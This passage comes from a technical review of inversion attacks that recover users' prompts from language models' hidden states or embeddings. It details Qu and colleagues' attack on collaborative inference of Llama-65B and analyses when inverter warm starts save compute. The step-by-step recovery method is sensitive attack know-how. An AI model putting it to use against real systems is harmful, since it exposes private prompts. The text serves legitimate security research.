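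Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do combine the two kinds of ranking in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, though with a fixed number of candidates. They study systems in which several participants each run some of a large model's layers and pass the states on. One participant is an attacker who tries to recover the prompt from the states they receive. In the main test, the attacker is the last of four participants and has to invert 60 of the 80 layers of Llama-65B.

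The attack first fits a continuous vector v̂ᵢ at every position, all at once, by minimizing

‖F(v̂) − A‖² + λ × sum over i of min over t of ‖v̂ᵢ − E(t)‖²

Here F is the part of the model before the attacker, A is the set of target states and E(t) is the embedding of token t. The second term penalizes vectors that are far from every real token's embedding. Without it, the search tends to find vectors that reproduce the states fairly well but lie far from the true embeddings.

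After 2,000 steps, the attack recovers tokens from left to right:

1. It takes the ten tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the fitted vector.
2. It adds the ten tokens that a smaller model, Llama-7B, considers most likely after the text recovered so far.
3. It runs each of these candidates through the target model and keeps the one whose state is closest to the target.

The search therefore tests at most 20 of the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens at each position. The two sets complement each other because the fitted vector is least reliable for punctuation marks and common words such as "of", which a language model can often predict from context. The fitted vector matters more for names and numbers, which are harder to predict. Using only one set lowered accuracy, but enlarging either set from 10 to 20 tokens made almost no difference.

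The next table gives token accuracy on 150 airline reviews, with and without each part of the attack.

| Fitted vectors | Nearest token, no test | Best of the tested candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the penalty | 38.5% | 65.1% |
| With the penalty | 54.9% | 88.4% |

Testing real tokens adds 27 points without the penalty and 34 with it. These gains support the earlier criticism of Embedding Recovery and Token Basis Selection, which stop at the nearest token.

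The best baseline in the study, a trained decoder, reached 22.8% token accuracy. Trained inverters can do much better, since Dong and colleagues' T5 inverter had a token F1 of 97 on familiar short prompts. Token accuracy also harshly penalizes a model that writes freely, because one missing word shifts every later token out of position.

### Where the candidate limit costs accuracy

An accuracy of 88.4% means about 12 in every 100 tokens are wrong, whereas Thomas and colleagues recovered nearly all their prompts without error. The models differ greatly in size, but the limit of 20 candidates is a likely reason for the gap. If the right token is in neither set, the attack has to choose a wrong one. Qu and colleagues prove that testing the whole vocabulary would recover the prompt perfectly, but reject this as requiring too much computation. A compromise would be to test more tokens from the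 language model's list whenever the best candidate's state is still far from the target.

The fitted vectors may not even save compute. Each optimization step runs the model forwards and then backwards to the input, which takes about as many operations per token as two tests. The 2,000 steps therefore take about as many operations as 4,000 tests per position, while Thomas and colleagues needed only about 100 tests. However, the optimization handles all positions in parallel.

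In a sample airline review from the study, the first 13 words contain errors, including the flight number JP650 becoming "pp250", but the remaining hundred or so words are correct. The early errors may occur because the language model has little context at the beginning. The example also shows that a search can recover after a mistake if it picks the closest candidate instead of requiring a match. The wrong prefix shifts every later state, but the right token can still be closer than the other candidates.

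This tolerance should help when the attacker's weights are slightly wrong. Qu and colleagues tested their attack on three models fine-tuned with LoRA, where the attacker didn't know the weights LoRA had added. The attack alternates between recovering the text and estimating those weights for five rounds, and it reached a token accuracy of 85% to 90%. By comparison, Token Basis Selection reached a token F1 of at most 43 when Dong and colleagues ran it with approximate weights. LoRA changes a model only in limited ways, so the attack might do worse against a model with more extensive fine-tuning.

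### When a warm start pays for itself

Suppose one run of a search from a random start uses c_s units of compute and succeeds with probability p₀. If we restart from a new random point after each failure, the expected number of runs is 1/p₀, so the expected compute per text is c_s/p₀.

A warm start adds the cost c_i of sampling a guess from the inverter and changes the chance of success to p₁. Training costs C_train, shared among N targets. The warm start is cheaper if

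C_train/N + (c_s + c_i)/p₁ < c_s/p₀

With enough targets, the first term becomes negligible and the condition becomes p₁/p₀ > 1 + c_i/c_s. Sampling a guess normally takes far less compute than a search, so almost any improvement in the success rate is eventually worthwhile. Solving the original condition for N gives the number of targets at which the compute saved equals the compute used for training, as in the break-even formula for an inverter used alone.

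For example, suppose a search takes 10 minutes, a guess takes one second, and training takes 192 GPU-hours, the figure for Vec2Text's slowest model. If a search from a random start succeeds 10% of the time, recovering each text takes 100 minutes on average.

| Success rate from a warm start | Cost per text, without training | Targets needed to repay training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 40 minutes | about 190 |
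| 11% | 91 minutes | about 1,300 |
| 10% | 100 minutes | never |
| 5% | 200 minutes | never |

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **The search can recognize success.** A re-encoding error of zero does this for logits and hidden states when the attacker has the exact model. Without such a test, nobody knows when to stop.
- **Runs are independent.** The inverter must therefore supply a new sample each time. Its single most likely guess would give every run the same start.
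- **Every target is equally hard.** If half the targets have a 20% chance and the rest none, the average is still 10%, but the search never finishes on the second half. In practice one would limit the number of runs and compare the cost per recovered text.
- **A run costs the same from either start.** A good guess may also let a successful run finish sooner, which the formula ignores.

It also makes sense to re-encode the inverter's guess before searching. If the guess is already correct, one pass through the model confirms it and no search is needed.

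For a fair comparison, p₀ should come from the best start that needs no training, which isn't always a random one. ADAPT builds its starting texts by beam search without an inverter, and in the slander test, copies of the output scored better than the inverter's samples on the measure the search optimizes.

### When it doesn't pay

In the slander test, exact match was zero from every start. When p₀ and p₁ are both zero, the training is not worthwhile for any number of targets. A better start can't fix an objective whose best value is at the wrong text.

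On unfamiliar targets, p₁ may fall below p₀. An inverter trained on ordinary prose will give a fluent guess for a random password, and the search then has to undo it. Alternating between warm and random starts limits the damage. In the example where warm starts succeed 25% of the time, alternating, with the warm start first in each pair, raises the average time from 40 to 54 minutes. If the guess is useless and p₁ is zero, alternating takes an average of 200 minutes per text, whereas warm starts alone would never succeed.

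A learned guess saves little time when the search is already fast and reliable. Given all the states and exact weights, the method of Thomas and colleagues takes about two minutes for a 50-token prompt. An inverter that reads the states could presumably rank tokens better than a language model that doesn't. But even if it reduced the search time to zero, training it for 192 GPU-hours would save GPU time overall only after about 5,800 prompts, assuming the two-minute search runs on one comparable GPU.

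### Single hidden states

Single hidden states seem the most promising case for a warm start. The true text almost surely has the smallest error, so minimizing the error is the right objective, but searches fail on all but short inputs. None of the studies above started a search on a single hidden state from a trained inverter's guess. The closest results are for text embeddings. Vec2Text reached about the same accuracy starting from its inverter's guess as from random tokens, but its corrector also takes the target embedding as input at every round, unlike an ordinary search. ZSInvert uses a language model to propose tokens, so it is closer to a learned proposal than to a warm start.

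Counting gives a rough idea of how good the guess would have to be. Take a ten-token input to GPT-2 and a guess with seven tokens right, without knowing which seven. The true text is then one of about

120 × 50,256³ ≈ 1.5 × 10^16

texts that differ from the guess in exactly three positions. That is fewer than the number of possible four-token inputs, of which SODA recovered 97% on GPT-2 Small. If only three tokens are right, about 10^35 texts remain. This is more than the number of seven-token inputs, of which SODA recovered 29%. The number of texts isn't the only thing that makes a search hard, but a guess probably has to be mostly right before it helps much.

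The tokens also have to be in the right places. If a guess is right except for an extra word at the start, a genetic algorithm could fix it with one deletion, but SODA would start with nearly every token in the wrong place.

SODA's decay would also need to change, because it would largely erase an initial guess within 100 steps unless the gradient favoured it. One could switch off the decay for a while after each of SODA's regular restarts and begin each restart from a new inverter sample, which would give dozens of warm starts in a single search.

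A useful experiment would compare this version with standard SODA, using the same total compute, on the final states of ordinary prompts of 10 to 20 tokens. A control run would give the inverter the state of a different prompt. If the resulting guesses helped just as much, the benefit would come from starting with fluent text, which a plain language model could supply without training on activations.
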